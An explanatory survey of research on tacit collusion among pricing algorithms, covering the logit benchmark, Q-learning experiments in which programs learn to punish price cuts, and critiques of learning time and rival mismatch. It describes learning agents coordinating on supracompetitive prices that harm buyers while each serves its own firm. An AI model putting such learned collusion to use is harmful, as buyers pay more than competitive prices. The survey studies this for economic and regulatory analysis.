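# Tacit collusion between independent pricing algorithms

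## Tacit collusion and how it is measured

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication. Explicit collusion also keeps prices above that level, but through an agreement or communication. Both harm buyers, but antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

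The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion has become more troublesome because sellers increasingly let software set their prices. Software can be a tool of an ordinary cartel, which colludes explicitly. In *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes an American case in which sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply the agreement. The OECD treats as a separate concern the possibility that programs might learn to collude tacitly on their own. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, simple learning programs arrived at high prices and punished price cuts without being instructed to.

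Each program in such a market acts for a firm, its principal, which has asked it to earn as much profit as it can. Buyers may pay more even when every program works as intended. The experiments, field studies and court cases on pricing software therefore bear on the wider question of whether harm can arise between agents that each do what their own principal asked.

### One round of competition

Suppose two firms each sell one product, choose their prices at the same moment and meet only once. Most experiments on pricing algorithms use one particular version of this market, with a demand formula that economists call logit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark of the field, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the same demand model for language models that set prices. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

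q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and a is the quality of each product, which Calvano and colleagues set at 2. The parameter μ measures how different the two products look to buyers. At their value of 0.25, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. As μ shrinks towards zero, the products become perfect substitutes and the cheaper one takes the whole market. The last term in the bracket represents the outside option of buying neither product, and equals 1 with a₀ set at 0. Each unit costs 1 to make, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period.

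The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price while the other stays put. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. When a seller raises its price a little, it earns more from each buyer who stays and loses the buyers who leave, and the two effects cancel where

price − cost = μ / (1 − q).

With the parameters above, the solution is a price of about 1.47. Each seller then serves 47 percent of buyers and earns about 0.223 per period, while the remaining 6 percent buy nothing.

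A single firm that owned both products would lose profit only when buyers left the market, not when they switched between its products. The condition becomes price − cost = μ / (1 − 2q), and the solution is the monopoly price, about 1.92. At that price, 27 percent of buyers go without, and each product earns about 0.337, roughly 50 percent more than under competition. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same market, gives the competitive price as 1.4729 and the monopoly price as 1.9250. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

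Both sellers would prefer that they both charge 1.92 rather than 1.47, but in a single round neither can rely on the other to do so. If one seller charges 1.92, the other's most profitable price is about 1.66, which raises its profit to 0.412 and lowers the first seller's to 0.201.

| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
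| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The rival's best reply to a price of 1.66 is 1.55, the best reply to 1.55 is 1.51, and prices keep falling until they reach 1.47, where undercutting no longer raises profit.

### Why repetition can keep prices high

Most sellers compete repeatedly, which changes their incentive to cut prices. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.92 as long as the other has always done so, and charge 1.47 forever after any price cut. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price gains about 0.074 once (0.412 less 0.337, calculated before rounding) but loses about 0.115 in every later period.

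How much the later periods count depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about the present, and a seller with a δ close to 1 is very patient. Write π_M for the monopoly profit, π_N for the competitive profit and π_D for the profit from the best price cut. Keeping the price high is worth π_M / (1 − δ) in total, and cutting it is worth π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ). The high price holds if

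δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N) = (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent and set δ at 0.95 in their main experiments. At that δ, keeping the high price is worth 6.75 to each seller, while cutting it and being punished permanently is worth only 4.65. The threat is also credible because when the rival charges 1.47, the best reply is also 1.47, so a seller loses nothing by carrying out the punishment.

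Permanent punishment is harsher than necessary. At a δ of 0.95, if the sellers charge the competitive price for one period and then return to 1.92, the seller that cut its price loses more (0.109) than it gained from the cut (0.074). This one-period punishment works for any δ above roughly 0.65. The sellers can also collude at a price below the full monopoly level. At 1.70, the grim trigger sustains collusion from a δ of about 0.17, because undercutting a moderate price gains little.

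Firms are therefore usually patient enough to collude. A δ of 0.39 describes a firm that values a dollar of next period's profit at 39 cents, and for a firm that changes its prices every day the true figure is close to 1, unless it expects the market to vanish. Coordination is harder. Repetition makes a price of 1.92 possible, but also 1.70 and a range of other prices, with various punishments to support them, and charging 1.47 forever remains an equilibrium. The theory does not determine which equilibrium sellers will reach. To collude without talking, they must arrive at compatible high prices and at a response to price cuts that each of them expects. Economists have turned to experiments mainly because the equations show that collusion can hold once it exists but are little help in predicting whether two independent programs would ever find it.

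Tacit collusion is easier in markets with few sellers, similar products, high barriers to entry, transparent prices and frequent interaction, according to Canada's Competition Bureau in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025). Pricing software most directly affects transparency and frequency. It can collect rivals' prices all day and respond at once, so a seller that cuts its price has less time to profit from it. But fast responses may also undermine collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) cites theoretical work by Sannikov and Skrzypacz on sellers that see each other's actions only imperfectly. Such sellers may react too quickly to a misleading signal, and collusion then breaks down.

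### High prices that are not collusion

For economists, collusion means more than high prices. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, for whom it requires a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that answers a rival's price cut with low prices and later returns to high ones, so that cutting is unprofitable. (The grim trigger is the extreme case, in which prices never return to the high level.) Without such a strategy, a seller charging 1.92 could earn more by cutting its price.

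Pricing programs sometimes miss out on profit. A second-hand book about flies reached a price in the millions of dollars on Amazon, apparently because two sellers' programs each set their price as a multiple of the other's. If one program multiplies by A and the other by B, prices grow exponentially whenever A × B exceeds 1. This was a mistake, because a seller earns nothing from an offer that no one accepts. In a subtler case, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak simulated learning programs in 2008 that chose quantities instead of prices. The programs restricted output below the competitive level, which raises prices, and the researchers called this collusion. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. The threat of punishment can't explain that result, because a seller needs memory to punish a rival and must care about the future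 to be deterred. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that those programs had failed to learn their best strategy.

This matters to them because a firm would soon drop a program that badly misses profits, they argue, but has no motive to drop one that colludes well. Their argument assumes that the firm can tell the two apart, which may be difficult from inside one company, because it can't see what profit a lower price would have brought until somebody tries it. Buyers pay the same price in both cases, but the distinction still affects what a regulator should look for. Researchers can test which case they have in a simulation by forcing one program to cut its price and watching what the other does next, or by removing the programs' memory and seeing whether prices fall.

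### The profit gain

To compare experiments, researchers need a scale on which competition and monopoly have fixed places. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain, written Δ (delta):

Δ = (average profit per seller − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In the example, the denominator is 0.337 − 0.223, or about 0.115 using unrounded profits. The profit gain is 0 when sellers charge the competitive price and 1 when they charge the monopoly price. If both charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304 and the profit gain is 0.71. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "collusion index".

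Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so a price of 1.70, only halfway between the two, yields 71 percent of the extra profit. Collusion therefore looks milder in a study that reports how far prices have risen than in one that reports profits. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports an average price of 1.6461 before any intervention, which is 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers that both charged exactly that price would have a profit gain of about 57 percent.

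A small profit gain can arise without collusion, because the programs in these experiments choose from a short list of prices, 15 in the standard design, that does not include the exact competitive price. If both programs pick the nearest price above the competitive one, the profit gain is about 12 percent.

The profit gain also doesn't measure how much buyers lose, because it is a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and that gap varies from market to market. In the standard market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* sets the cost of production to 0 instead of 1. With the other parameters unchanged, the competitive price is about 0.50 and the monopoly price is about 1.73, more than three times as high. The same profit gain would therefore mean a much larger price increase for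 buyers.

### From fixed rules to learning programs

British Airways seems to have been the first company to use pricing software, in the 1970s, and hotels followed. The early programs, which Calvano and colleagues call "adaptive" in their 2019 paper, either applied a fixed rule, such as charging a set fraction of a rival's price, or estimated demand from past sales and computed the best price from the estimate. A program that always picks the best reply to its rivals' recent prices lowers its price in steps from 1.92 to 1.47, as described above. To collude, it would need a programmer to add instructions about which high price to aim for and how to punish a rival's price cut.

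Sceptics of algorithmic collusion argue that programmers at two rival firms are unlikely to write matching instructions without talking to each other, and that the code itself would be evidence of what they were doing.

Learning programs weaken that argument. They use reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The programmer decides what information the program may react to, how often it should experiment with prices that do not currently look best, and how much weight recent experience gets, but the program develops its strategy from experience. If two such programs learn to charge a high price and to protect it with punishment, no one at either firm has written anything incriminating or needs to know that it happened. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that these programs are often much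 simpler than the deep learning behind modern artificial intelligence.

Automated pricing is common. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices. In 2017 the European Commission reported that most retailers tracked competitors' prices online, and that two thirds of those used software to adjust their own prices in response. Canada's Competition Bureau says that over 60 companies now offer algorithmic pricing services in the country.

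Figures for AI in particular are lower. *Digital Commerce in Germany* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, uses a 2025 survey of 505 trading companies with at least ten employees. Of these, 13 percent already used AI to optimise prices and another 47 percent were planning or discussing it. In *The rise of AI pricing* (2026), Adams, Fang and colleagues counted US job advertisements that mention both pricing and AI skills. Their share of all pricing job advertisements rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, but peaked at only 1.5 percent, in 2021. Larger firms were more likely to post them. The count probably misses many smaller firms that use AI pricing, because a shop that rents its pricing software doesn't need to hire anyone to build it.

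The number that matters for tacit collusion is how many markets have two or more rivals whose programs learn, and neither the survey nor the job advertisements provide it. Wide use in one country or trade also does not imply wide use in another. When the Competition Bureau (2025) closed its investigation of rental housing in November 2025, it found that Canadian landlords had not used pricing software widely enough to substantially harm competition.

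## The 2020 experiment in which Q-learning sellers punished price cuts

Firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use, and collusion is hard to detect from prices alone. Calvano and colleagues therefore simulated a market. They placed learning programs in the logit market described above and let them compete until their behaviour settled. They then examined both the prices and the strategies behind them, whereas most earlier simulations had reported only outcomes such as prices.

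The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Few firms are likely to set prices with Q-learning alone, but the researchers chose it because it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and because it shares its basic architecture with the far more sophisticated programs that mastered Go and chess.

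### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each situation it can encounter and one column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best prices afterwards. In this experiment, a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

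In a normal period, the program finds the row for last period's prices and charges the price with the highest value in that row. It then observes its profit and the new pair of prices, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [ profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation ]

Here s is the situation, p is the price the program charged, δ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight new experience gets. The bracket contains a new estimate of what the choice was worth, which is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the best option in the next situation.

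Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last period, the price on the programs' list that is closest to the monopoly price. Suppose also that one program's table gives a value of 6.00 both to charging 1.93 again and to cutting the price to 1.66. The program tries 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.93, and earns about 0.414. If the highest value in the row for the new situation is 5.50, then with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95 the updated value of the price cut is

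0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.414 + 0.95 × 5.50) ≈ 5.95.

If both sellers had charged 1.93 again, the program would have earned only 0.337, but it would have remained in a situation worth 6.00, and the value of charging 1.93 would have risen to about 6.01. The price cut earns more at first but ends up with the lower value because it leads to a less profitable situation. A program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without any instruction about retaliation. If the rival tends to retaliate, the rows that follow a price cut acquire low values, which gradually lower the value of the cut itself.

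A program that always chose the highest value would learn nothing about prices that happened to look bad at the start. With probability ε, it therefore ignores the table and picks one of the 15 prices at random. This exploration declines over time according to

ε = e^(−βt),

where t is the number of periods so far and β sets the speed of the decline. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β is 0.000004. The programs begin by choosing entirely at random. They still do so 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent of the time after 500,000 and 2 percent of the time after a million. Random choices alone take a program to each cell about 20 times.

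A single Q-learning program in an environment with fixed rules will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. Two programs that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The researchers could only run the simulation and check afterwards whether the programs had settled down and how good their strategies were.

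### The design

The 15 prices were equally spaced between 1.43, just below the competitive price, and 1.97, just above the monopoly price. The two sellers had equal costs and equally good products, and their programs used the same learning and exploration rates. Each program started with a table of the profits it could expect against a rival that priced at random. Neither program had any information about demand or could send messages, but each could see the price the other had charged one period earlier.

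A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. The researchers capped sessions at a billion periods, but nearly all converged well before that. Convergence took about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical analysis of Q-learning, objects that such timescales are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

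Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 settings by combining 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting because random exploration makes every session different. Testing so many settings makes it hard to attribute the results to a lucky choice of parameters.

### High profits and few mistakes

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent in all of these settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level.

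The researchers looked more closely at the setting with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, where the average profit gain was 85 percent. Although the two programs started out identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. They settled on different constant prices in another 37 percent. In the remaining sessions, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually between two pairs of prices. Longer cycles occurred in 12 percent of sessions and had a lower average profit gain of 79 percent, which may reflect the difficulty of coordinating by trial and error.

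To check whether the high profits came from poor learning, the researchers held one program's final strategy fixed, calculated the best possible reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other program actually did. Both programs played best replies in about half of the sessions. Across all sessions, a program missed only about 0.2 percent of the profit available to it. The average profit gain when both played best replies was 85 percent, the same as in the full set, so mistakes can't explain the high prices.

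This test covers only the situations that the programs reached once they had settled. Across all 225 situations, including those that arise only after someone has departed from the usual prices, the programs very rarely played a best reply in all of them, and the average loss was just under 2 percent. They therefore came close to the standard game theorists usually apply, that carrying out a punishment should be in the punisher's own interest, but seldom met it.

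### One forced price cut

Once both programs had settled, the researchers tested directly for a reward-punishment scheme. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched what happened next. Of the sessions in which both programs had settled on the same constant price, nearly a fifth settled on 1.78, the most common price.

In the period of the forced cut, the rival still charges 1.78, because it can react only to the previous period's prices. One period later it cuts its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The rival's response is the same whether the forced cut was deep (to 1.43) or slight (to 1.74). The program that was forced to cut can now choose its price again, and on average it charges slightly more than its rival. Both prices then rise gradually, and in most cases they return to their old level after five to seven periods.

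Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cuts its price loses more than it gains. At 1.78, each seller earns about 0.32 per period. The cut with the largest immediate gain, to around 1.60, earns the seller about 0.03 extra, once. It then loses about 0.07 in a single period when both charge 1.54, and prices stay low for several periods after that. In the simulations, the program that cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. Across all starting prices, the punishment made the cut with the largest immediate gain unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

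After a small forced price cut, both programs lower their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to a resting point. The program that made the cut also keeps its price low as soon as it can choose freely, although its rival was still charging 1.78 one period earlier. Its table evidently already reflects the price war that usually follows. Settings with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

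The programs never learned to punish permanently, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues think exploration explains this. While the programs are learning, each regularly charges random prices, so permanent punishment would soon keep both at low prices. Only strategies that return to high prices after a punishment can sustain them through so many accidental price cuts. In 92 percent of sessions, the two programs returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible price pairs. The punishments were also milder than they could have been, since average prices stayed above the competitive level throughout.

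Beyond this general pattern, the strategies varied greatly between sessions. The price two programs settled on, and how severely they responded to each possible price cut, depended on chance events in their earlier interactions.

### Sellers without memory or foresight

If the high prices depend on punishment, they should largely disappear when the programs have no memory or give no weight to future profits. If they come from poor learning or a quirk of the simulated market, they could well remain, as they did in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations.

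The extra profits largely disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory or lowered the discount factor. Without memory, the profit gain fell to slightly more than the 12 percent that can arise without collusion. As the discount factor was lowered, the profit gain declined smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. That is just below the grim trigger's threshold of about 0.39, so the profits largely disappeared roughly where theory predicts.

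Contrary to the overall pattern, the profit gain rose slightly again as the discount factor fell below 0.35, although it remained small. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of the update formula. A lower discount factor gives recent profits more weight relative to what the table already contains, and a program that updates too quickly learns badly when its rival explores a lot.

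The controls provide further evidence that punishment kept prices high, because the high prices disappeared when punishment became impossible or irrelevant. A price war after the forced price cut would not prove this by itself.

### More sellers, unequal costs and random demand

The researchers also changed the market in various ways, one at a time, while keeping the learning and exploration rates fixed.

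| Change to the standard market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

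The programs collude less when there are more sellers, as theory predicts, but some of the decline comes from the learning method. A third seller increases the number of cells in each table from 3,375 to about 50,000, and a fourth to over 750,000, so the same amount of exploration visits each cell far less often. When the researchers adjusted the learning settings to partly compensate, the profit gain with three sellers rose to almost 75 percent. In early laboratory experiments with people, pairs of sellers often colluded tacitly, but groups of three rarely did and groups of four almost never did. In some later experiments, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

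Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder tacit collusion, because the sellers must find both a general price level and a way to divide the profit. In this experiment, unequal costs reduced the profit gain only moderately. Maximising joint profit would require the lower-cost seller to serve more of the market and the higher-cost seller to serve less, which could leave the higher-cost seller worse off than under competition. Since the programs couldn't pay each other compensation, they settled on prices that favoured the higher-cost seller and kept joint profit below its maximum.

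The researchers made demand random by varying the appeal of buying neither product from period to period. The programs had to set their prices before they knew how appealing that option would be. This randomness reduced profits but did not end collusion.

Random entry and exit weakened the punishment of price cuts the most. One seller joined or left the market at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Both programs played best replies in less than 10 percent of these sessions, punishments were mild, and a sizable fraction of price cuts paid off. The profit gain was still well above the competitive level, but the evidence that punishment sustained it is much weaker than in the standard market. The researchers tested each complication separately, so we can't tell from the table what would happen in a market with four sellers, unequal costs and random demand together.

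### Sellers that take turns

Rival firms are unlikely to update their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore let two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, following a 1988 model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Both sellers offer the same product and have no costs. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and sellers with equal prices share it. Buyers demand 1 − p units at a price of p. The programs choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5.

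Each program reacts only to its rival's current price, so its table has just 49 cells. It can punish a cut without a record of earlier prices because the rival's low price is still in force when the program's turn comes.

Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them, the programs settled on a fixed price that gave them more than the competitive profit, and neither could have done better against the other's strategy. In 241 of those 667 sessions, they reached the monopoly price. Theory predicts that patient sellers who take turns setting prices will earn profits above zero even in the most competitive outcome, and Klein counted a session as collusive only if profits exceeded that level.

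Klein also forced a price cut in the 241 sessions at the monopoly price. Prices spiralled downwards, the program that made the cut lost money overall, and prices returned to 0.5 after a few periods. In each session the price jumped back all at once, but the jumps occurred at different times, so the average recovery looks gradual, much as it does in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* repeated Klein's design and sorted 1,000 sessions by their final prices. Only a minority of the pairs of programs settled on the monopoly price. Others settled on a different fixed price or kept moving through price cycles. An average price somewhat below the monopoly level may therefore describe few of the individual sessions.

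Klein's finding of stable collusion in a market with alternating moves depends heavily on a short list of prices. When the programs can choose among 25 prices instead of seven, they undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply and the descent begins again, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. The same program makes the costly jump every time, and the other profits from it. Prices and average profits stay above the competitive benchmark, but hardly any sessions end with both programs playing best replies, because the one that always jumps could earn more with a different strategy. These sessions therefore don't meet Klein's definition of a collusive equilibrium.

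### When sellers can't see what their rivals do

In the experiments so far, a program could always see its rival's price. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, took that information away. They used a classic model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the market then determines a single price:

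price = d − (output of seller 1 + output of seller 2)

Demand, d, is either 290 or 310 in each period, with equal probability. Under competition, each seller produces 100 units and earns 10,000 on average. If the two jointly maximised their profit, each would produce 75 units and earn 11,250 on average. The programs can choose among 15 output levels between 70 and 105.

After each period, a program sees only the market price. If the price is 20 lower than before, demand may have fallen from 310 to 290, or the rival may have produced 20 more units. For about a third of the possible prices, the program can't tell which happened, even though it knows its own output.

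The programs still achieved a profit gain of about 76 percent. To measure how much the missing information mattered, the researchers ran three comparison experiments in the same market:

| What each program sees | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's output | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Market price only | 89.60% | 76.25% |

With constant demand, the market price reveals the rival's output. In that case, programs that saw only the price had a higher profit gain than programs that saw the output directly, perhaps because they had a much smaller table to fill. Random demand lowered the profit gain by about 4 percentage points when programs could see each other's output and by about 13 points when they couldn't. The researchers attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect monitoring. That loss roughly doubled when demand varied more widely, between 250 and 350, but the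 profit gain was still 72 percent.

Programs in this market punish by producing more, which pushes the price down. On average, the lower the last price was, the more a program produced. The extra output is too small to keep the price as low as it was, so the price rises a little, the next response is milder, and the price war fades over several periods. A program that remembers only one period can't count how long a punishment has lasted, but it can tell from the current price how much remains.

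The programs also start price wars after a fall in demand, even when neither has deviated from collusion. Green and Porter's theory implies that sellers must do this. If they ignored low prices whenever weak demand might be the cause, a seller could secretly expand its output without triggering a price war. These price wars are why collusion is less profitable when sellers can't observe each other.

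Cost changes that affect only one seller create a similar difficulty, even when prices are visible. A rival that lowers its price may be undercutting, or its costs may have fallen. Retaliating against every price cut would start price wars over ordinary cost changes, but excusing too many would make undercutting profitable. Calvano and colleagues did not include lasting cost changes of this kind in their 2020 experiment and acknowledged that such changes might make collusion harder to sustain.

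## Whether the result survives realistic learning times and unlike rivals

The Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment took at least 400,000 periods to settle, and each competed against a rival with the same algorithm and settings. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that neither condition is realistic. The paper first circulated in 2022, and *Management Science* published a revised version in 2026. In their view, Q-learning takes too long to raise the profits a firm cares about, and a firm could earn more with a simple alternative. Rivals would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and price lists, and the 2026 version concludes that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

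The three researchers argue that simulations with Q-learning don't show that independent firms would end up colluding by accident. They do expect that programmers could build an algorithm that colludes well, and two of them have worked on such designs.

### Profits that arrive too late

The Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment took about 850,000 periods to learn, on average. If a firm changes its price every hour, that is about 97 years. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) points out that even at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface allowed, learning would take more than three years. Faster price changes also help only if enough customers respond in each period for the program to learn from its sales.

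*Artificial Collusion* measures the delay before collusion against the firm's objective, total discounted profit. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the 2020 experiment, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 percent to that total, so collusion that begins after 400,000 periods is worth practically nothing.

The figure of 165 depends on a discount factor that doesn't suit hourly pricing. A firm that discounted profit by 5 percent every hour would value a dollar earned tomorrow at 29 cents. The researchers also consider a daily discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent. At that rate, about 3 percent of the present value of a steady profit stream comes after year 97, so the objection also applies to a realistic firm, though less strongly.

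Raising the discount factor in the simulation doesn't solve the problem. In the standard market, the profit gain starts to fall as the factor gets very close to 1. More exploration might offset this, but it would delay convergence further.

During the first 165 periods, the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive sellers, with a profit gain of about 50 percent, because most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive price. When the researchers centred the price list on the competitive price, random pricing earned over a fifth less than competition would. Any extra profit a firm makes within its effective horizon therefore comes from the choice of price list rather than from collusion.

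### Why Q-learning is slow

To find out what causes the delay, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. A program that remembers one period then has only 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check all 256 pairs. They found three equilibria, and in each one both sellers use the same strategy. The first strategy always charges the low price, and the second is the grim trigger. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.

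The two collusive equilibria don't exist while the programs explore a lot, because punishment can't deter a rival that cuts its price at random. With a discount factor of 0.95, the grim trigger becomes an equilibrium when the rate of random choices falls below 52 percent, and win-stay, lose-shift when it falls below 29 percent. In the two-price simulations, the rate reached these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. Under the slower schedule of the 2020 experiment, the rate reaches 29 percent only after about 308,000 periods, although the threshold may differ with 15 prices.

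Even then, the programs have to find the high price by trying it at the same time. If both currently rate the low price higher, this happens only by chance, with a probability of about 2 percent in period 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent in period 40,000. A program that tries the high price alone loses money and learns to avoid it.

In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of the pairs of programs settled on the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, 2 percent on the grim trigger and 4 percent on permanent low prices. The remaining 53 percent reached no equilibrium. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium. When the researchers made exploration decline ten times as fast, only 16 percent of the pairs reached a collusive equilibrium.

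The two-price market also shows why a forced price cut can mislead. Suppose sellers A and B each lower their price only after A has undercut B. If someone forces A to cut its price once, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A loses money overall, as if B had punished it. But B could undercut A in every period and A would never respond, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium.

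This example is a reason not to infer collusion from the price pattern alone. It doesn't establish that the programs in the 15-price experiment behaved this way, and the researchers say many of those high prices may have been collusive. It also doesn't explain why the extra profits largely disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory.

### Training before entering the market

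Calvano and colleagues suggested that a firm might avoid the long wait by training its program in a simulation first, but den Boer and his co-authors reply that a firm has to learn its customers' demand from actual sales. By contrast, a program can practise a board game such as Go against itself because the rules are known. The initial table in the 2020 experiment contained average profits that a real firm couldn't have calculated without knowing demand.

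A program trained in advance may also be unable to collude with a rival it did not train with. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the standard market, switched off learning, and then matched programs from different pairs. Prices were 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price in the original pairs, but only 13 percent of the way in the new ones.

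Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar but let the algorithms keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then partly recovered. According to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, the recovery took roughly 40,000 periods, or four and a half years at hourly pricing. Training in advance therefore considerably shortens the wait for collusive profits but doesn't remove it.

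The amount of memory each program has may explain why high prices depend on a particular partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that programs paired with new partners returned to competitive prices on average. But prices stayed high with new partners when each program could react only to its own last price.

### A faster learner

Calvano and colleagues suspected that more advanced algorithms would learn to collude sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price is in each situation, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to set the price. In some sessions, two such programs reached high prices protected by punishment within 50,000 periods, which is just under six years if prices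 are set hourly.

Three features make soft actor-critic faster than Q-learning. A Q-learning table treats prices of 1.66 and 1.70 as unrelated options, so a program has to try both many times. Soft actor-critic uses a neural network, which changes its estimates for similar prices together and so can learn about prices it hasn't tried. It also learns from batches of stored observations, whereas Q-learning uses each observation once. Finally, it can explore less where one price is clearly good and more where its estimates are uncertain, while Q-learning explores at the same rate everywhere.

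Frick also had the programs maximize average profit per period instead of discounted profit. This avoids the implausible discounting described above. A discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, though close to 1, makes a dollar earned a year from now worth practically nothing.

Across 100 sessions, the profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, compared with 85 percent for Q-learning in the 2020 experiment. The average was also below the roughly 50 percent that two programs would earn by picking prices at random from the standard list. The size of the profit gain is therefore weak evidence of collusion here, and the case for collusion depends largely on how the programs respond to price cuts.

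Frick forced one seller, for one period, to charge the most profitable price given the rival's last price, then compared the seller's profits with what it would otherwise have earned. The abstract reports that punishment made such cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations, but the introduction refers to 36 percent of tested deviations, and the results table supports the introduction. Each session provides two tests, one for each seller, and 36 percent of all tests showed no gain from cutting. A session is in equilibrium only if neither seller gains, so at most 36 percent of sessions can be in equilibrium, and fewer if only one seller gained in some sessions.

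An unprofitable price cut doesn't prove that the rival is punishing it either. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 percent of the price cuts tested brought no gain. At such prices, a seller gains little by undercutting, whatever the rival does. The later cases are more convincing because prices had risen and the rival responded to the cut by charging a low price for one period. The two sellers then returned to high prices by matching each other's small increases. When Frick repeated the price cut for five periods, 83 percent of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so.

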